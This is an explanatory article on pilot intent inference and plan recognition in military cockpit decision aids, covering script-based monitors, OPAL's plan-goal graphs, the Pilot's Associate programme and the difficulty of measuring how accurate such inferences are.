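# Pilot intent inference and plan recognition in cockpit decision aids

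## What it means for a cockpit computer to infer a pilot's intent

Pilot intent inference is the use of an onboard computer to work out what an aircraft's crew is trying to do. The crew doesn't state its goal, so the computer forms a hypothesis from the switches the pilots press, the controls they move, the state of the aircraft and usually a flight or mission plan. Researchers began working on the idea in the early 1980s, mostly for military aircraft. They hoped that a computer with a fair idea of the pilot's goal could rearrange the displays, catch slips and take over some of the work. The best-known example is the Pilot's Associate, a US Air Force project for single-seat fighters. Miller and Dorneich (2006), in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, counted more than 15 major programmes, in at least five countries, that applied its central ideas in aviation or elsewhere. They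 conservatively estimated the cost at 240 million US dollars.

An aid that shares a pilot's work has to identify which task the pilot is doing. One way is to have the pilot enter that information. Early decision-support programs worked roughly like this. Callantine, Mitchell and Palmer (1999), in *GT-CATS*, describe operators supplying facts in question-and-answer sessions while the program did the reasoning. That is tolerable for diagnosing a fault when there is time, but not in a helicopter under fire, because every answer takes some of the attention that the aid is meant to save. This is why it is attractive to have the computer infer the task from observation instead.

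Callantine and colleagues define intent inference as inferring a human operator's intentions from the state of the system and the operator's observed actions. It is a special case of plan recognition, the general artificial intelligence problem of finding the plan that best explains a sequence of actions. Freedman and Zilberstein's *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition* (2019) represents any such problem as a triple (*KB*, *O*, *H*), where *KB* is a knowledge base holding what the observer knows, *O* is the sequence of observations, and *H* is the list of hypotheses. Recognition means using *KB* to match *O* to a member of *H*. In a cockpit, *O* is the button presses and manoeuvres, and *KB* holds the procedures, the mission plan and the aircraft's state. *H* contains only the goals that the designers listed, so the system cannot infer a goal they left out, even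 when the pilot is plainly acting on it.

Freedman and Zilberstein separate plan recognition (what the agent is doing overall) from activity recognition (what it is doing at the moment) and intent recognition (why it is doing it). Cockpit engineers have mostly not made such fine distinctions, and use "intent inference" to cover both the goal and the plan.

*A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 2013) distinguishes keyhole recognition, in which the observer watches someone going about their normal business, from intended recognition, in which the person cooperates and acts partly in order to be understood. Pilots move the controls to fly the aircraft, so a cockpit aid normally has to do keyhole recognition.

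Inferring intent is still easier in a cockpit than in most other settings. Callantine and colleagues restrict their method to engineered systems in which the computer has access to the system's state, the operator's goals and the standard procedures. In *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, Miller and Hannen (1999) make a similar point about the US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an aid for attack and scout helicopters. Military crews, they argue, train so heavily on set procedures that their tasks are reasonably well scripted. But the computer cannot detect anything that leaves no trace in the controls, such as a glance out of the window or a change of mind.

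### The same actions, several goals

In an invented example, the pilot of a scout helicopter turns left, slows down and swings a camera round to a new bearing. The pilot may want to photograph a bridge, get a better look at a vehicle that could be hostile, or start an attack. All three goals call for the same actions in the same order.

Freedman and Zilberstein define this ambiguity precisely. A sequence of actions is *non-distinctive* if it begins a best possible plan for each of two different goals. The length of the longest such sequence, the worst-case distinctiveness, is the number of actions an observer may have to see before it can tell the goals apart from the actions alone. In the helicopter example it is at least three, assuming that turning, slowing and slewing is the best way to begin each job. A better matching algorithm does not help, because the actions do not contain the information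 needed to distinguish the goals.

When the same actions could serve different goals, the context may show which one the crew is pursuing. Goldman and colleagues give the example of an imaginary space station where opening an access panel and starting a generator are steps towards both more electrical power and more oxygen. Power is the likelier goal if the crew is preparing for a spacewalk, but a recent drop in the oxygen level makes oxygen likelier. Making oxygen also requires switching on the oxygen generator, and the longer the crew goes without doing so, the stronger the case for power. Goldman and colleagues argue that earlier formal models could not use this kind of evidence because they could not represent an action that has not happened yet.

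The same reasoning applies to the helicopter, here with made-up numbers. Suppose the only possible goals are photography and attack. The three actions are equally likely under either, so they don't change the odds set by the context. Suppose the mission plan lists the bridge, which makes photography four times as likely as attack. Suppose also that a pilot about to attack selects a weapon within ten seconds nine times out of ten, and that a pilot taking photographs never does. If ten seconds pass and the pilot hasn't selected a weapon, the odds for photography rise tenfold, from 4:1 to 40:1, because this is certain under photography but has a probability of one in ten under attack. If an earlier radar warning had made attack four times as likely as photography, the same ten seconds would leave photography ahead by only 2.5:1, which is a weak basis for acting on the pilot's behalf.

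A NASA prototype described in *Conceptual Design of Goal Understanding Systems* (1988) tracked the likelihood of competing pilot goals over time, using the phase of flight, the pilot's activity and radar findings.

Real behaviour is more complicated than the example. Goldman and colleagues note that one action can serve two plans, that people interleave unrelated plans, and that an operator with nothing else to do will glance at a reading for its own sake. Their model also allows the observer to take actions. If the aid turned the camera, the movement is not evidence of what the pilot wants, and a program that counts it as evidence will end up confirming its own guesses.

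### What an aid does with an inferred goal

Inferring a pilot's goal is useful only if something changes as a result, and either the pilot or the system has to make that change. *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition* (Funk and Miller, 2001) applied Oppermann's distinction between adaptable and adaptive user-support systems to cockpits. Users adjust an adaptable system themselves, while an adaptive system makes the adjustments for them. Oppermann had found that people with adaptable systems typically use a small fraction of the available adjustments and otherwise put up with a poor set-up, because learning the options takes effort beforehand and using them takes effort on the spot. Intent inference seems to solve this problem because the system makes the adjustments.

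Funk and Miller, who had worked with inferred intent in both the Air Force and the Army programmes, did not think it was a complete solution. They proposed a three-way trade-off between how well a system fits itself to the situation, how much work it gives the user, and how unpredictable it is. For a given quality of fit, letting the machine make the adjustments reduces the pilot's work but adds surprises. These include actions that are technically right but that the pilot did not expect, so inferring the goal correctly may not be enough. Funk and Miller doubted that any system adapting to complex situations could both reduce workload and be perfectly predictable. They based this position on experience and offered no measurements for it.

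An associate system is an ambitious form of adaptive aid. Miller and Hannen define it as a collection of aiding programs that together behave like a capable human. It covers roughly the same range of activities as a human expert, takes initiative when necessary but generally follows its human colleague's lead, and coordinates its activities. Conventional automation, however sophisticated, performs a single function without reference to the operator's goals. Miller and Dorneich add that an associate's actions should always serve those goals and, whenever feasible, have the operator's authorisation, given either in flight or beforehand.

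Such a system can use an inferred goal in three main ways. It can choose what to display, because the information a pilot needs depends on the current plan. It can catch errors, because an action that makes no sense under the current goal may be a mistake. It can also reallocate tasks between the pilot and the automation.

The harm from a wrong guess depends on what the aid does with it. Suppose the aid infers that the helicopter pilot is photographing the bridge when the pilot is in fact moving to attack. If the aid only manages displays, the wrong page comes up and the pilot presses a button to dismiss it. If it looks for errors, the pilot's choice of a weapon triggers a needless warning at a bad moment, but the weapon stays selected. If it reallocates tasks, it may lock the camera onto the bridge and radio a routine report to headquarters, which can't be recalled. The pilot then has to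 notice that the camera is pointing away from the enemy, understand why, and take it back, all while flying the attack.

The ranking is not absolute, since an aid that removes the wrong symbol from a map can hide something the pilot needs, and missing information is hard to notice. But the third use carries the most risk because the aircraft acts on the aid's mistake. Miller and Dorneich note that associate systems, where operators allowed it, could act on communications, sensors, flight and even weapons, and that an error in manoeuvring or firing can kill the pilot immediately. Designers responded by limiting the choices in advance. In the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, for example, the crew could authorise the system to consider leaving a report on an enemy sighting to the copilot, to the automation with the copilot's approval, or to the automation alone. Miller and Hannen report that time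 and money ran out before this feature could be included in the 1998 simulator trials, so the pilots' assessments from those trials do not cover the third use.

### How to tell whether the inference is right

Funk and Miller wrote that it had proved difficult to make these systems "correct enough" for users to accept them. Correctness is hard to measure because a pilot's intent can't be observed directly. Developers have used four main measures.

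One way to check an inferred intention is to compare it with an expert observer's interpretation. *Operator Function Modeling* (Mitchell, 1990) describes such a test of OFMspert, a program that inferred the intentions of people running a simulated NASA satellite control centre. An expert read logs covering 30 hours of work by ten operators and wrote down the purpose of each action. The researchers compared these interpretations with the program's, action by action. The expert knew the full state of the system at every moment but had no access to the operators' thoughts. The comparison therefore shows whether the program interprets actions as an expert would, but both could be wrong about what the operators intended.

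For that reason Mitchell's group ran a second test, which compared the program's inferences with the operators' own spoken accounts. Two operators explained what they were doing as they worked, and the experimenter asked "Why?" when they fell silent. These accounts are closer to the intention itself, but the sample was small, and the experimenter still had to translate loose talk into the program's vocabulary, sometimes by looking at what information the operator used next. Across the two tests, many of the mismatches came from browsing and planning ahead, goals that were missing from *H* because the program's model of the job did not include them.

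In a lighter variant, operators only answer yes or no. Callantine and colleagues report that the developers of OPAL, the program that later inferred intent in the Pilot's Associate, interrupted people running a small process-control system with messages that named a goal or plan. Some messages came from OPAL's inferences and others were random. The operators said yes reliably more often to OPAL's messages, which shows only that the program did better than chance, a low standard.

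The third measure is the share of actions explained. GT-CATS, built by Callantine and colleagues, tracked airline pilots' use of autopilot modes on a simulated Boeing 757/767. This activity tracking is a restricted form of intent inference that deals only with observable activities, not with the pilot's psychology. It gave the researchers an unusually firm standard of truth, because an explanation was correct if it named the mode that the aircraft actually engaged. Of 2,089 pilot actions, GT-CATS predicted and correctly explained 51 per cent, and it correctly explained another 28 per cent after the fact, for a total of 79 per cent. The report's headline figure of 94 per cent also includes 13 per cent that the program would have explained after adjustments nobody had yet made, and 2 per cent that were pilot errors. Neither figure reflects the 317 predicted actions that the pilots never performed.

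How many actions a program can explain also depends heavily on what counts as an explanation. OFMspert linked each action to every current task it could possibly support, and a rule that broad will leave few actions unexplained.

Finally, developers can ask pilots how well the system infers their intent. After the 1998 trials, Miller and Hannen had eight pilots rate the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate on scales from one to five. Intent estimation was running for only one task, reacting to an enemy contact. The pilots' average rating for how often the system recognised that the crew meant to do this was 4.15, slightly better than "frequently". False triggers, in which the system inferred that intention and acted on it when the crew meant to carry on past the threat, averaged 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then". The ratings are pilots' impressions, recorded after long, busy missions.

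Such figures cannot show which system did best, because they come from different measures, and the same inference can score differently on each. In the helicopter example, suppose the aid infers that the pilot wants to photograph the bridge, when a glint in the trees has actually caught the pilot's eye. An expert comparing the log with the mission plan would probably also choose the bridge, so the aid would be marked correct. If the pilot, thinking aloud, mentions the trees, the aid would be marked wrong. If the measure is the number of actions explained, the aid scores three out of three, because the turn, the slowing and the slewing all fit a plan that is under way. A check against the autopilot would confirm that the pilot had selected a new heading, but not why. In a questionnaire an hour later, the pilot remembers only that a useful picture came up and gives a rating of four. These scores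 cannot be converted into one another. A rating of 4.15 out of 5 does not mean that the system was right 83 per cent of the time, and it cannot be ranked against the 79 per cent of actions that GT-CATS explained.

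## From procedure scripts to plan-goal graphs in the 1980s

Checklists were an easy place to start because crews do much of their work in a fixed order. A program that stores the checklist can infer what the crew is doing by finding their place in it. In the early 1980s, John Hammer, William Rouse and Sandra Rouse built an aid of this kind for twin-engine aircraft to catch procedural errors such as skipped steps.

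The aid held the flight procedures as a script, a stored, ordered procedure against which a program matches the actions it observes. The script was hierarchical, with large procedures containing smaller ones, down to single steps. Callantine and colleagues describe how the program used it to identify correct actions, omitted actions and inexplicable actions, which fit no script. A display dimmed each step as the crew performed it.

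A simplified drill for an engine failure shows how the sorting works. The pilot must shut off the fuel to the dead engine, turn its propeller blades edge-on to the airflow to reduce drag, and then switch off its ignition. If the pilot does this in order, all three actions are correct. If the pilot switches off the ignition before turning the blades, the pilot has omitted a step. If the pilot shuts off the fuel to the working engine, the action is inexplicable, because no script calls for it. The program can catch both mistakes without any information about how an engine works.

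Hammer (1984), in *An intelligent flight-management aid for procedure execution*, described a program that compared the state of the aircraft with a model of the procedures to determine when the crew should start a procedure, when they had started it, and when they had completed each step. Because the program tracked changes in the aircraft's state, it worked whichever crew member carried out a step. But it could not detect whether the crew had made a check that changes nothing, such as reading the oil pressure.

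The researchers tested the script aid on recordings of four two-person crews flying a simulated twin-engine aircraft in three scenarios: a normal flight, an engine failure and a failure of the landing-gear status indicator. The recordings contained the aircraft's state, the crew's individual actions and transcripts of their conversation. Hammer's evaluation also used data from an earlier experiment on a Link GAT-II simulator, probably the same recordings. The program found nearly all the errors that human judges had found, and some they had missed.

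This result is good, but it addresses only whether a program can read a log of a procedure as well as a person can. It comes from very few crews and measures only detection, so a program that also flagged many correct actions would score just as well. Pilots would soon switch such a program off.

Callantine and colleagues write that the computer-based aid "virtually eliminated" procedural errors compared with paper checklists. A test on recordings can't show this, because the crews had finished flying before the program processed the data. The finding more likely comes from an experiment with the computer display, such as the one Rouse, Rouse and Hammer (1982) reported in *Design and Evaluation of an Onboard Computer-Based Information System for Aircraft*. If that experiment is the source, the improvement may be due more to a better checklist than to inferring the crew's intent.

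### Why scripts were not enough

The idea of a script came from research on how computers could understand stories. In 1977, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed that people use stored sequences of actions to understand everyday events. Their standard example is a restaurant visit. Someone who reads that a man ordered lobster and left a tip will assume that he ate the lobster, because eating comes between ordering and tipping in the script. *Procedural Error Monitoring and Smart Checklists*, a NASA presentation, proposed basing cockpit monitors on script-based programs. The monitor would infer the crew's current plan, predict their next actions and warn them of possible errors.

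When an event in the script is missing from the input, a story-reading program assumes that it happened, but a cockpit monitor has to treat the gap as a sign that it may not have. The monitor's approach is reasonable only if the script gives the only correct way to do the job.

Scripts work more or less well for a checklist, but not for a fighter pilot who meets a hostile aircraft and may attack, evade or withdraw, each in several ways. A designer could in principle write a script for every combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A mission with five stages and three ways of doing each has 3⁵, or 243, possible courses. People also interleave tasks, and two five-step procedures can be mixed in 252 orders even if each keeps its own steps in sequence.

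Scripts also leave out the reason for each step. When a fault rules out the normal step, a competent pilot gets the same result another way. A program with only a script then records one omitted action and one unexplained action, although the pilot has made no mistake.

Work on error detection then went in two directions. One replaced the script with a model of the equipment. *Pilot interaction with automated airborne decision making systems*, a progress report on NASA-funded research, describes the script program as dealing mainly with routine slips during checklists. The researchers then moved to device models, first in an aid for detecting faults and then in a warning system that they hoped would prevent errors of every type. A device model represents how the aircraft's systems behave, so a program can judge an action by its consequences, whatever procedure the pilot is following. But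 establishing that an action is harmless doesn't show what the pilot wants to do next, and a program that selects displays needs that information.

Norman Geddes kept procedure scripts but added a representation of the pilot's goals. He presented the approach in a 1985 conference paper, *Intent Inferencing Using Plans and Scripts*, and developed it in his 1989 doctoral dissertation at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The resulting program, OPAL (Operator Plan Analysis Logic), used scripts for the parts of the pilot's job that have a set procedure, and a network of goals and the plans that could achieve them for the rest.

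### The interface that needed the inference

Geddes and his colleagues wanted to use inferred intent for more than alarms. In *An Architecture for Intelligent Interfaces* (1987), Rouse, Geddes and Curry outlined a support system that would sit between an operator and a complex machine. The system would use a single model of the operator to manage displays, catch errors and reallocate tasks. That model had to estimate the operator's activities, awareness and intentions, and predict the operator's remaining capacity and likely performance.

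Many of the other estimates in this design depend on the pilot's intent. If a pilot has begun an approach to land, the plan indicates which information the pilot will need, how busy the pilot's eyes and hands will be over the next few minutes, and which actions would be mistakes. The Pilot's Associate, which adopted OPAL, used intent in a similar way. According to Callantine and colleagues, its interface used the inferred plans to predict the pilot's performance and needs, classify errors, and predict their consequences. Predicting consequences is useful because a harmless slip isn't worth interrupting the pilot for.

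A single model keeps the parts of the interface consistent, since the displays and the error monitor use the same inferred goal. But a wrong inference affects every part at once. If the interface wrongly infers an approach to land, it will show the wrong page, misestimate the pilot's workload and query correct actions.

### The plan-goal graph

The network in OPAL is a plan-goal graph. Its main nodes are goals, which are outcomes the operator wants to bring about; plans, which are ways of achieving those goals; and actions, which are single things the operator does, such as pressing a switch. Each high-level goal has below it the plans that could achieve it, and each of those plans has its own subgoals below it. Goals and plans continue to alternate in this way down to the lowest plans, which lead to individual actions.

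In a plan-goal graph, the plans under a goal are alternatives, any one of which may achieve it, and the subgoals or actions under a plan are what that plan requires. Because the graph lists the alternatives for each stage separately, it avoids needing a script for every combination. A task with five stages and three ways of doing each needs 15 plans in the graph, compared with 243 complete scripts.

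A plan may also have a script, which in OPAL is a loosely ordered sequence of the actions the plan requires. The loose order allows some of the variation that would be an error under a strict checklist.

The structure alone would allow far too many explanations, so the designer adds three kinds of restriction, which Callantine and colleagues define as follows:

- *Feasibility constraints* belong to the links between plans and goals. They give the range of conditions in which the plan can effectively achieve the goal.
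- *Ambiguity constraints* also belong to these links. They matter when one plan can serve several goals, and they state which use is normal in the current conditions.
- *Exclusions* belong to the nodes. Each plan or goal has a list of others that cannot hold at the same time, and the designer can make an exclusion depend on the state of the system.

A feasibility constraint can rule out an explanation. An ambiguity constraint reflects standard practice, so the program will misinterpret the actions of a pilot who has a good reason to depart from it.

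The graph describes the job in general. To represent what a particular pilot is doing at a particular moment, OPAL keeps a set of active instances, which are concrete cases of nodes. For example, "attack the aircraft now approaching from the north" is an instance of the node "attack a hostile aircraft." The program starts with the active goals and plans that follow from the overall mission, and the active instances at any later moment are its estimate of the pilot's intent.

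This method is not specific to flying, because all the knowledge about aircraft is in the graph and its constraints. Geddes later worked on office software too, and *Method and system for dynamic business process management*, a patent he and Hosmer filed in 2000, included an "intent interpreter" for a company's information system.

### From an action to a goal

When OPAL detects an action, it looks for an explanation in a fixed order:

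1. It compares the action with the active scripts. If one of them contains the action, OPAL explains the action as part of that procedure.
2. If no script matches, it uses the graph to check whether the action supports a plan that is already active.
3. If that fails too, it follows the links upward from the action and looks for other plans and goals that the action could support in the current situation. The constraints decide which of these paths are open.
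4. If it finds no path, it identifies the action as a possible error.

This order usually saves the program from searching the rest of the graph, because most actions continue something the pilot has already begun. It also builds in the assumption that the pilot is carrying on as before. If the first step of a new plan also fits the old one, OPAL explains it as part of the old one and doesn't detect the change until the pilot does something the old plan can't account for.

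OFMspert's broader linking rule, applied to an operator function model in place of a plan-goal graph, keeps more interpretations open but settles less.

OPAL's search uses logic rather than probability. Miller and Dorneich write that the Air Force and Army associate programmes inferred intent mainly by logical deduction from the mission plan and the aircraft's functional capabilities, and they cite Geddes's 1985 paper for the method. Deduction lets an engineer trace every inference back to a link and a constraint. But a path through the graph is either open or closed, so when two stay open, the procedure above does not indicate their relative likelihood.

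### A fighter guarding a tanker

A toy graph for a fighter protecting a tanker has three top-level goals: keep the tanker safe, survive, and return home.

| Plan | Goal it can serve | Constraint on the link |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol near the tanker | Keep the tanker safe | Feasible while fuel is above the reserve |
| Attack the hostile aircraft | Keep the tanker safe | Feasible with at least one missile left |
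| Withdraw | Survive | Feasible with enough fuel to get away |
| Dash at full power | Get within missile range (subgoal of attacking) | Normal if the hostile aircraft is ahead |
| Dash at full power | Get out of the enemy's range (subgoal of withdrawing) | Normal if the hostile aircraft is behind |
| Prepare a missile | Have a weapon ready (subgoal of attacking) | Feasible with at least one missile left |
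| Land | Bring the aircraft home | Feasible only at low altitude |

Attacking and withdrawing are mutually exclusive. At the start, the mission activates "keep the tanker safe" and "patrol near the tanker". The patrol plan's script includes sweeping the sky with the radar.

The pilot starts a radar sweep. The action is in the active script, so the search ends at the first step.

The radar picks up a hostile aircraft, and the pilot lights the afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust for more thrust. Neither the patrol script nor the patrol plan includes this action, so OPAL has to search upward. Lighting the afterburner is part of the full-power dash, which has two branches above it. One runs through "get within missile range" and "attack" to "keep the tanker safe", and the other through "get out of the enemy's range" and "withdraw" to "survive". The fighter has two missiles and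 plenty of fuel, so both are feasible.

Two plans now explain one action, and OPAL must use the ambiguity constraints to choose between them. If the hostile aircraft is ahead, the normal reason for a dash is to close the distance, so OPAL would infer an attack. If it is behind, OPAL would infer a withdrawal from the same throttle movement. If it is off the wingtip, neither condition holds, and the exclusion prevents both plans from being active together but gives no reason to prefer one. If the pilot then switches on the missile, that action leads only through "prepare a missile" to "attack" in this graph, so the attack becomes active and the withdrawal is ruled out.

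The hostile aircraft turns away and the pilot goes back to the tanker. At 6,000 metres, with the tanker just ahead, the pilot lowers the landing gear. The only plan in the graph that uses the landing gear is landing, which isn't feasible at this altitude. OPAL finds no path and identifies a possible error.

Lowering the landing gear may well be an error, since the pilot could have reached for the wrong lever. But perhaps the airbrakes have jammed, and the pilot is deliberately and sensibly using the drag of the gear to slow to the tanker's speed. The system's output is the same in both cases.

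### Early tests and unwritten plans

Tests came early but used simple tasks. Sewell, Geddes and Rouse presented *Initial Evaluation of an Intelligent Interface for Operators* at a conference in 1987, the same year as the architecture paper. The first evaluation of OPAL itself was the yes-or-no test on a small process-control system.

The process-control test was a sensible first step, but it left out most of what makes air combat hard, including an opponent trying to upset the operator's plans. Callantine and colleagues remark that settings like satellite control, where they did their own work, are much more benign than air combat, which let them design and test their ideas a little at a time. The test's yes-or-no format also gave an operator who rejected a goal no way to name the right one.

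For more than a decade, outsiders could check the logic of the plan-goal graph but had little evidence of how well it worked in a fighter. When Callantine and colleagues reviewed the field in 1999, they found that the existing data on intent inference were classified, proprietary, or drawn from tasks simpler than managing an airliner's autopilot modes.

OPAL treats an action as a possible error when it finds no path from the action to a goal. This inference is fair only if the designers have included every legitimate plan in the graph. That is close to true for an airline checklist, because the airline specifies the procedure and trains its crews to follow it. It is much less likely to be true in combat, where pilots have good reason to do things an opponent doesn't expect.

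Adding the missing plans is laborious. Each new plan needs links, feasibility limits and rules for ambiguous cases, and developers have to consider which existing plans it excludes. A graph with 100 plans contains 4,950 pairs of plans. Most pairs raise no difficulty, but a mistake about one can rule out a correct explanation. Developers have to repeat this work when new weapons and tactics are introduced.

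Adding plans also makes some errors harder to detect. Suppose the designers learn of the jammed airbrakes and add "slow down with the landing gear" as a plan feasible at moderate speeds. A pilot who does this on purpose no longer gets a false warning. But unless the designers restrict the plan to cases where the airbrakes have failed, a pilot who grabs the wrong lever also gets no warning, because the slip now matches a plan. OPAL would then add "slow down with the landing gear" to its active plans, and the displays would change to suit a manoeuvre the pilot didn't intend.

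## Inferred intent in the Pilot's Associate, 1986–1991

OPAL moved from the small process-control test to a fighter cockpit in the Pilot's Associate, a programme run jointly by the US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (Cox, 2009) dates the programme from 1986 to 1992. Miller and Dorneich put its start in 1985, when teams led by the aircraft makers Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas each received a contract worth about US$40 million. Geddes worked with Lockheed's team, which used OPAL to infer the pilot's intent.

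The two sponsors had different aims. DARPA wanted to advance expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists), and in particular to get several of them working together in real time. The Air Force wanted to know whether such software could make its fighters more effective and more likely to survive after 1995. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) sets out both aims in a passage that Miller and Dorneich quote. A team could meet DARPA's aim by showing that the programs worked together, without counting how often the software correctly inferred the pilot's goal.

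### Two assessors, two planners and an interface

Banks and Lizza describe the Pilot's Associate as five cooperating programs. Situation Assessment tracks the world outside the aircraft, and System Status tracks the aircraft's equipment. The Tactics Planner responds to immediate threats. The Mission Planner works out how those threats affect the plan from the pre-flight briefing, and may have to find a new route. The pilot-vehicle interface connects all four to the pilot. In a 1990 workshop paper printed in Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), Lizza and three colleagues add a sixth program, an executive that coordinates the others.

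OPAL was part of the interface, but Callantine and colleagues report that it also supplied input to the Tactics Planner. This is useful because the planner can stop proposing attacks when OPAL infers that the pilot is withdrawing. But if the inference is wrong and the pilot follows the resulting advice, the pilot's next few actions will seem to confirm the inference.

### From a turn to a changed display

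An encounter with a missile site shows how a single action could pass through these programs. The manoeuvre and the Tactics Planner's rules come from a paper by Keith Levi and colleagues at Honeywell in the same Wright Laboratory volume. The rest of the example is invented, but it uses functions that the programme's papers describe.

A fighter is flying towards its target when a surface-to-air missile site ahead switches its radar from searching to tracking it. The radar picks out aircraft by the Doppler effect, the shift in an echo's frequency when an object moves closer or farther away. In a manoeuvre called a Doppler notch, the fighter flies at right angles to the line between it and the radar, so its distance stays nearly constant. Its echo then has almost no shift, and the radar has trouble separating it from the echo of the ground.

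1. Situation Assessment reports the tracking radar. The report satisfies the Tactics Planner's condition for selecting the notch plan.
2. A second rule compares the fighter's heading with the right angle. The fighter is pointing almost straight at the site, so the planner proposes a new heading and the interface displays it.
3. The pilot presses nothing to accept the proposal, but rolls left and starts turning towards the new heading.
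4. The turn isn't in the script for flying the planned route. OPAL searches its plan-goal graph and finds that a turn can support the notch plan while a radar is tracking the aircraft. It infers that the pilot is evading the missile site.

The interface can now change the displays, using its list of the information that each plan requires. Callantine and colleagues describe a program that adds displays until it has shown everything required or run out of screen space. For the notch, it might show the site's bearing and radar mode.

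Whether a heading is a mistake also depends on the inferred intent. In the version of the plan by Levi's group, the fighter's heading must stay within 7.5 degrees of perpendicular to the direction of the radar. At 250 metres a second, this keeps its speed towards or away from the radar below about 33 metres a second. If the pilot straightens out 20 degrees short, the planner suggests the notch heading again. But the pilot's heading might be correct if he or she had abandoned the notch and returned to the route.

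The system may also take over a task. For example, it can release chaff, strips of metal that confuse radar, without asking if the pilot authorised this before take-off. Meanwhile, the Mission Planner recalculates the route, and the Tactics Planner checks the radar until the radar goes back to searching, which counts as success.

But suppose the pilot never looked at the suggested heading and was turning left to rejoin another fighter. Every step would happen the same way. Suppose also that the screens have room for eight items, rejoining requires six, and the notch requires five different ones. If the notch's five items are displayed first, only three of the six the pilot is using will fit. The chaff also cannot be recovered once it is released.

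### McDonnell's plan to run a pilot model backwards

The McDonnell team started from the human performance model, a type of simulation that cockpit designers already used to predict what an operator would do in a given situation. Such a model goes from the situation to its demands, then to a plan for meeting them, a procedure, and finally the pilot's behaviour. In *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, McCoy of McDonnell and Boys of Texas Instruments proposed running the model in reverse. The computer would observe the behaviour, identify the procedure, infer its purpose and the demands it met, and deduce what situation the pilot must be responding to.

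The last step provides a check, because the computer can compare the situation it deduced with the one the assessors report. If a pilot begins the drill for an engine fire, the computer deduces that there is a fire. If System Status reports a healthy engine, either the computer has misinterpreted the pilot's actions or the pilot is mistaken about the engine.

McCoy and Boys list several responses for when the pilot's behaviour doesn't match the computer's prediction. The computer could revise its estimate of what the pilot is doing. It could perform a skipped step or point it out, depending on how much automation is in force. It could also warn the pilot that the current procedure doesn't suit the situation, or infer that the pilot has misunderstood the situation. They give no rule for choosing among these responses, which is a serious omission because only the first assumes that the computer,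 rather than the pilot, was wrong.

Pilots could also state their intent directly. A pilot could say "fence check", and the computer would carry out the whole sequence of actions the phrase stands for. Some inferences were modest. If a pilot opened the "Systems" menu shortly after signs of engine trouble, the computer would infer that the pilot wanted the detailed engine page. The evidence for that inference is good, and a mistake would do little harm.

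McCoy and Boys also describe a parallel plan in the Super Cockpit, an Air Force programme that aimed to surround the pilot with real and computer-generated sights, sounds and touch sensations. Its design included a "Pilot Intent Inference Engine", and the Pilot's Associate would have been one of the systems available through it. A program that chose the displays in such a cockpit would control much of what the pilot could see, so misreading the pilot's goal could do more harm than showing the wrong page. McCoy and Boys report no tests of either intent program.

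### Permission before take-off and permission by action

McCoy and Boys expected inferred intent to help turn the pilot from an operator into a manager, who would specify what to do and leave the details to the computer. By 1990, Lizza and colleagues wrote that the Pilot's Associate had entirely reversed the early idea of the pilot as a manager who approves or rejects recommendations. They wanted pilots to concentrate on flying and fighting while the machine supported them. This makes intent inference more important, because a pilot who acts without instructing the computer leaves it to work out what would help.

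The developers looked to two-seat fighters for a model of this relationship. Zenyuh, Small, Hammer and Greenberg, of the contractor Search Technology, describe their findings in Taylor and Reising's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1995), the proceedings of a later workshop. Experienced crews might speak only once every 10 to 15 seconds, yet each member did a great deal without asking. Zenyuh and colleagues concluded that each crew member must have some model of when it is all right to act, so an electronic crew member would need something similar.

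In the Pilot's Associate, a program called the Mission Support Tool supplied part of that understanding on the ground. Pilots used it to assign tasks to themselves or the computer for each stage of the mission. They could also try out different divisions of work, tactics and display preferences. Lizza and colleagues thought that squadrons or flights would probably do most of this tailoring, because air forces need standard procedures. They admitted that how much tailoring the system allowed depended more on cost and schedule at the time than on design philosophy.

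A set of "Principles of Interaction" covered what happened in the air. The pilot was in charge, the computer had to behave predictably, and it had to monitor the pilot, not the other way round. A pilot could respond to a proposed plan in four ways:

- approve or reject it explicitly, with little effort;
- approve or reject it before the mission;
- approve or reject it implicitly, by acting;
- ignore it, with predictable results.

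Another principle required that controlling the system take less effort than the system saved. This favours implicit answers, where the system treats the way the pilot flies the aircraft as the response to a proposal. Suppose a proposal takes one second to read and one second to answer, and saves three seconds of work if the pilot accepts it. If the pilot accepts half the proposals, each saves an average of 1.5 seconds but takes two, so the pilot would do better without them. With implicit answers, each proposal takes only the one second needed to read it, so the proposals become worthwhile.

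The drawback is that the computer now has to infer the pilot's answer. A pilot who turns towards the suggested heading may be accepting the plan or turning for another reason. One who flies straight on may have rejected the plan, not noticed it or not yet acted on it. The principles distinguish between rejecting a plan and ignoring it, but the pilot's actions can look the same in both cases.

A pilot who knows that a turn counts as "yes" may learn to compensate by turning promptly to make the answer clear, or by holding off to avoid giving one. In Goldman and colleagues' terms, this moves the problem from keyhole recognition towards intended recognition. It also adds a small task to the pilot's work and gives some control movements a second purpose.

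The computer would take on tasks according to the pilot's workload and what the pilot had authorised in advance. Lizza and colleagues acknowledged that the pilot might therefore not know who was responsible for what at any given time. They left it to real-time tests to determine whether that confusion was tolerable.

### What the demonstrations tested

Miller and Dorneich report that each team had completed a simulated full-mission demonstration by 1991. Lizza and colleagues give the most detailed account of the earlier demonstrations, based on Lockheed's system. Demonstration 2, halfway through the first phase, used a realistic but narrow slice of a mission, with events chosen to show the system's range more than its depth. Demonstration 3, at the end of that phase, used a more complicated mission, more detailed knowledge and a medium-fidelity cockpit simulator.

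In both demonstrations the software needed about six minutes to compute one minute of flight. The demonstrations could show that the programs exchanged sensible results, but not that they could keep up with a pilot. In the air, a result that should take one second would have taken six, and in that time two fighters approaching each other at a combined 600 metres a second would have come 3.6 kilometres closer.

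Speed was one of the main goals of the second phase, which began in early 1990. The developers were rewriting the software in C++ for hardware that included aircraft processors. Demonstration 4 was to be a piloted full mission in real time, followed by several fighter scenarios to measure the system's usefulness. Lizza and colleagues put off experimental validation until then. They wrote that preliminary studies and subjective evaluations already suggested significant benefits, but gave no measurements.

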